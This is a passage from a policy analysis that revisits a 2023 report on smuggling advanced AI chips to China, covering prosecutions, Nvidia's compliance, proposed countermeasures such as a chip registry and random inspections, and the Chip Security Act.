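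This judgement looks weaker now. Hao Global, Janford Realtor and Lui's company were all American, and Hao Global and Lui's company account for about $460 million in goods that prosecutors say smugglers exported or tried to export. A company with hardly any assets was able to order 2,400 chips from a major manufacturer.

The 2023 IAPS report had contrasted buying chips in the United States with buying them in a third country, but smugglers could buy in the United States and still use a third country as cover. In the Lui case, according to EconoTimes, the paperwork listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination and looked valid when the goods left. Shipments to either country needed no licence at the time, so a customs officer would have had little reason to stop them.

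The cases do not show that most smuggling starts in the United States. American prosecutors can most easily reach people and companies in the country, and every US case in the table involves an American company as buyer or supplier. If BIS is better at catching smugglers at home, as the IAPS report argued, domestic front companies will make up a larger share of prosecutions than of smuggling.

CBS News found that US companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). These deals have not been proven to involve smuggling, but they put another company between the original seller and whoever ends up with the chips.

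### Nvidia's vetting of its customers

The IAPS report considered Nvidia's vetting one of the two main obstacles to large-scale smuggling, along with the attention that big orders attract. A trade expert told the authors that large exporters of sensitive goods typically have hundreds of compliance staff. Nvidia also had commercial reasons to know its customers, since it wanted buyers who could pay and would come back. But the authors noted that people who bought from distributors usually had little or no contact with Nvidia.

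By 2025 Grunewald was less confident. In the CNAS paper, Grunewald and Fist wrote that AI chip companies typically lack defence companies' deep experience with sensitive exports.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to the later indictment, at least $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China between late April and mid-May of that year. Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia in that case, and Huang may not have known of the shipments. But his statement was wrong as a description of the market. Hsu has since admitted to smuggling Nvidia chips in the months before Huang spoke.

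After the Supermicro charges in March 2026, Nvidia said that "strict compliance" was a priority and that it was working with customers and the government (quoted in Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*).

Nvidia would find it harder to blame its customers in the Taiwanese case. Prosecutors there described a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan as the "central figure" in the scheme, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). This is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, and the allegation has not been tested in court. The 2023 report had suggested that someone inside Nvidia might ignore warning signs in return for a bribe or to win promotion with a big sale.

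Most of the other cases reveal more about the companies between Nvidia and the final buyer than about Nvidia itself. Hao Global ordered from Lenovo, and the Southeast Asian company bought from Supermicro. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) likewise found in July that enforcement gaps remained among resellers and distributors. But people with industry experience told Grunewald and Aird that Nvidia decides which customers receive its chips even when they order through a server maker. If that was still true in 2024 and 2025, Nvidia had a chance to question the Southeast Asian company's orders.

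Dent (2026), in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, wrote on 2 October that US officials had also highlighted gaps in Nvidia's own due diligence. On 30 November Nvidia announced plans for a compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board. Huang was due to answer questions from Congress about export controls that same week.

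## The six proposed countermeasures and what became of them

Fist and Grunewald began with about ten possible measures against smuggling and narrowed them down after consulting government and industry experts. Grunewald and Aird presented six. They had high confidence in two, a registry of exported AI chips and a larger budget for BIS, and offered the other four for further study: due-diligence duties for exporters, licence requirements for likely transit countries, an interagency programme, and end-user verification programmes in Southeast Asia.

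The IAPS report estimated that if the US government adopted all six measures, the chance of large-scale smuggling in 2025 would fall from one in five to one in twenty or less. This estimate was a judgement given in a footnote, with no calculation and no breakdown by measure. The one-in-five forecast now looks much too low, so the expected relative reduction of at least three-quarters is more useful than the probabilities themselves.

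The IAPS report also argues that stricter enforcement would probably not harm relations with China. New export controls might, it argues, but governments generally accept that other governments will try to stop smugglers. A reviewer who knew more about China and international relations disagreed that policy changes matter more to relations than enforcement does.

### A registry of exported chips

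In 2023 BIS did not know where exported AI chips were or who was supposed to own them. Under the registry proposal, anyone who exported or reexported controlled chips, or transferred them within a foreign country, would have to tell BIS each chip's model and serial number (or a more secure identifier), its end user, and the building meant to house it. BIS had required similar reports for high-performance computers from 1996, but that requirement had fallen out of use.

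With a registry, BIS could see which countries were receiving large numbers of chips, and its inspectors would know how many to expect at a site. The registry would also allow random inspections, and Fist and Grunewald described how these might work in their 2023 paper for CNAS. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips at random and tell their owners to mail them to a nearby US commercial office. Staff there would read each chip's identifier, look for tampering, check where the package had come from, and return the chip within a day or two. The deadline would be too short for an owner to get a chip back from China unnoticed. An owner who failed to send one could face an investigation or an order blocking further purchases.

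Replicas like those in the alleged Supermicro scheme should fail such a check when someone tries to read their identifiers, and smugglers would not know in advance which chips BIS would ask for.

Grunewald and Aird thought random inspections, backed by penalties, would make both of their smuggling scenarios extremely hard to sustain. They suggested that BIS could start with the reports alone and add inspections once it suspected moderate or large-scale smuggling.

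### How many chips BIS would have to inspect

BIS would not need to find every smuggled chip, only to learn whether smuggling was happening on a large scale. Suppose the registry lists S chips and N of them are missing. A chip picked at random is where it should be with probability 1 − N/S, so the chance that n checks all miss the problem is (1 − N/S)ⁿ. For a chance p of finding at least one missing chip, BIS needs:

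n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

The table shows the number of checks needed to detect 10,000 missing chips, rounded up.

| Chips on the registry | Share missing | Checks for 90% confidence | Checks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 10 million | 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Grunewald and Aird give higher figures for 90% confidence, with 500 checks for 1 million chips and 4,600 for 10 million. The figures are higher because Fist and Grunewald, in the CNAS paper, wanted 90% confidence for every six-month period and doubled the checks to get a yearly total. Doubling the checks has the same effect as raising the confidence to 99%, because two samples that each have a 10% chance of missing the problem have a 1% chance of both missing it. Fist and Grunewald proposed inspecting one chip in 2,000 each year as a rule of thumb.

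Larger losses are easier to detect. If 3% of the registered chips were missing, 76 checks would be enough to detect the loss with 90% confidence. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is about 3% of the world's AI computing capacity, so a working inspection programme would probably have found losses of that size quickly.

Fist and Grunewald attributed most of the cost to staff. They assumed 33 employees at $300,000 each, or $9.9 million a year, plus about $0.9 million for equipment and a stock of replacement chips. Each inspection would add $200. The total is $10.9 million a year for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000, hence the report's estimate of $10 million to $12 million. They planned for a capacity of 30,000 inspections a year, which would cost about $17 million if fully used. A pilot that used some of BIS's existing end-use checks could cost less than $1 million.

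### Objections to the registry

Cloud companies might see a registry as excessive government monitoring. Grunewald and Aird argued that it would involve little monitoring of individuals, because large companies own nearly all controlled chips. They also pointed out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already tracks some devices containing radioactive material.

Another objection was the burden on business. The report estimated that reporting would take about one full-time employee per exporting company, since the big vendors already track their sales in software. Inspections would cause some disruption, but data centres already have to replace broken chips. Fist and Grunewald estimated that about 100 of every 2,000 chips fail each year, while BIS would borrow one.

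A harder problem is that exporters and resellers might report false information or nothing at all. Grunewald and Aird relied on random inspections to deter this. Inspections can show that a registered chip is not where its owner says it is, but BIS can only select chips from the registry, so it could not inspect one that nobody had reported.

The report describes one version of this gap. A chip that smugglers buy inside the United States and ship out under a false label would never enter a registry of exports. BIS could close the gap by requiring reports of domestic sales as well, but the report says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority to do so. The later cases against American front companies show that this weakness is serious.

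BIS had not created the registry by June 2025, when Grunewald and Fist were still asking for a way to track exported chips.

### More money for BIS

BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal year 2023, less than the National Endowment for the Arts. About $36 million paid for a programme to police imports, which left $155 million for export controls and management. Grunewald and Aird found that this core budget had barely grown since 2018 after inflation, although BIS had taken on the chip controls and the new restrictions on Russia.

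They thought that about $50 million more a year would substantially reduce the chance of large-scale smuggling. The money could pay for the registry, more investigators and inspections, and better data analysis. Three weeks later, in the CNAS paper, Fist and Grunewald asked for about $57 million, which covered the registry and roughly $45 million of improvements that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, had proposed in 2022.

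According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS's budget was still $191 million in June 2025, a cut after inflation. About $55 million of that went to enforcement. By then the White House had requested $313 million for the 2026 fiscal year, a 64% increase. Grunewald and Fist urged Congress to approve the request. They argued that the money would probably pay for itself in fines, since several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million.

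### Due diligence and licences

The due-diligence proposal would have used a licence requirement to make sellers check their customers. BIS would approve licences by default if sellers met certain conditions. They might have to inspect a buyer's premises before or after delivery, have staff in the United States approve each sale, and forbid buyers by contract from reselling chips without a BIS licence. To limit the paperwork, BIS could apply the rule only to risky countries or to orders of more than 100 or 1,000 chips.

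Grunewald and Aird wanted approval by US staff partly because a local employee might work against the company's interests. Their example was a Turkish subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway that had sold goods to Iran. The charges against an Nvidia manager in Taiwan suggest that the concern was reasonable. The Supermicro case casts some doubt on inspections by sellers, since Supermicro's own compliance team allegedly counted replicas.

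Under the other, stricter licensing proposal, BIS would judge exports to likely transit countries case by case and could refuse them. The report again suggested ways to reduce the burden, such as reviewing each buyer once and then allowing unlimited sales to it.

BIS extended its licence requirements to more countries in October 2023, within weeks of the report. The report probably had little influence on the decision, because Nvidia had already disclosed in August that the US government planned to restrict sales of the A100 and H100 to some customers in other regions, including parts of the Middle East. The new requirements covered Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but not the other seven countries on the report's list.

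In January 2025 BIS went much further with the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips. BIS never enforced the rule, and in May it announced that it would withdraw it. Exporters could therefore still ship the chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence while much of the alleged smuggling in the criminal cases took place.

That changed on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule and restored the earlier requirements for other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting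 GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS did not add Taiwan or India, though smugglers have allegedly used both.

The new requirement exempts chips going to companies that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there, as long as someone reports the transaction to BIS. These reports would give BIS a small part of the information a registry would contain. But the exemption could help smugglers who set up an American front company like Hao Global, depending on how closely BIS checks the reports.

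In the same rule, BIS also requires chip exporters and data centres to do due diligence on their customers, including checking whether anyone in China owns or controls them. These duties support a new restriction on renting computing power to Chinese companies, so they differ somewhat from the conditions on large chip orders that Grunewald and Aird proposed.

### Help from other agencies and governments

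The proposed interagency programme would bring together staff from BIS, the FBI, the CIA and other agencies to work on AI chips. They would watch the supply chain for diversion, help BIS check buyers and investigate violations, and advise on enforcement strategy. Existing groups such as the Disruptive Technology Strike Force did only some of this work. In 2025 Grunewald and Fist again called for closer cooperation, this time through a joint team of BIS and intelligence analysts.

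The last proposal was to have governments in Southeast Asia carry out end-use checks, since BIS lacked the resources to do enough of them. BIS could train their officers, and the United States could offer something in return through a trade agreement, although negotiations might take years. Grunewald and Aird also considered penalizing countries with a lot of diversion, but did not recommend it.

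The US government has since turned to penalties. In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the export control system. Such threats might persuade governments to do more checks, but they do not provide the training or staff to do them well.

### The 2025 recommendations

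Grunewald and Fist published a new list of six recommendations in June 2025. It kept the main ideas of the 2023 report but relied more on chip companies and technology.

| 2023 proposal | Closest recommendation in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Chip registry | Requirement to notify BIS of exports, reexports and changes of ownership |
| About $50 million more for BIS | The White House's full request of $313 million |
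| Due-diligence duties for exporters | Stronger checks by chip companies and distributors, with reports to BIS |
| Licences for key third countries | None, though licences could require location verification |
| Interagency programme | Joint work by the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies |
| End-user verification in Southeast Asia | None |
| None | Location verification |
| None | Rewards for whistleblowers and lawsuits by private citizens |

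The whistleblower proposal is modelled on a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. The programme pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that their tips lead to. The commission had paid out $2.2 billion since 2011, which implies penalties of between $7 billion and $22 billion. In April 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill for a similar programme on export controls. Informants could be especially useful against the cloud-front scenario, because employees might notice things that an inspector would miss.

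Location verification would let owners prove that their chips are not in China. In one design, a server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Singapore would show that the chip is not in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, because a poor connection could also cause it.

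Grunewald and Aird had mentioned tracking features built into chips as a more severe alternative to the registry. Grunewald and Fist recommended a software version, and suggested that BIS could make regular proof of the chips' location a licence condition for foreign buyers.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced a bill along these lines, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the mechanism could be facility inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips. The department could therefore comply without requiring any location technology.

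Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, criticised the committee's version because it calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. Smugglers who know when an inspector is coming can prepare. Rehman has no legal training, but the Supermicro allegations support the point, and random selection was central to the 2023 inspection proposal. The department could still make its audits random.

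The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

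Nvidia's own plans make the claim of infeasibility harder to defend. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require some foreign customers to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. The requirement applies to neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It does not show that the software would work against an owner determined to disable or deceive it.

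Support for the Chip Security Act grew in November 2026 after a spying scandal, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Congressional leaders had needed only his approval to add the act and two other bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the act was close to becoming law. As of 4 December the leaders had not released the final text, so the act's exact requirements were not settled.

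### The limits of enforcement

Even perfect enforcement would leave Chinese companies some legal access to advanced chips. In late 2026 the US government still allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, although Faisal reports that Nvidia had stopped making them. Chinese companies could also rent the best chips in foreign data centres. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this by requiring a licence for data centres that supply Chinese companies with a significant amount of computing power. Existing suppliers have 90 days to get one, and the rule exempts commercial recommendation systems such as those used by online shops.

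Enforcement also does little about chips already in China. Grunewald and Aird cited this as a reason to act early, before Chinese buyers could build up a stockpile. They noted that a built-in feature might one day disable a chip that was not with its rightful owner, but that would not help with chips sold without the feature.

Critics of the 1990s computer export controls argued that the technology was advancing too fast for the controls to keep up, that buyers could link weaker machines together, and that lost sales would slow American innovation. Grunewald and Aird acknowledged that people were making the same arguments about the chip controls. A registry does not address these arguments, because they concern whether the controls are worth enforcing at all.

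Fist and Grunewald replied in the CNAS paper that enforcement can help without being perfect. Ideally, they wrote, it would limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, too few for a leading AI lab. If that failed, it would at least make each chip more expensive and force China to spend more to keep up. Later estimates of more than 100,000 smuggled chips a year put the first goal far out of reach for now. The second is more realistic, but Chinese buyers were apparently willing to pay about 50% extra for smuggled servers in 2025, so enforcement would have to raise the price well beyond that to reduce demand much.
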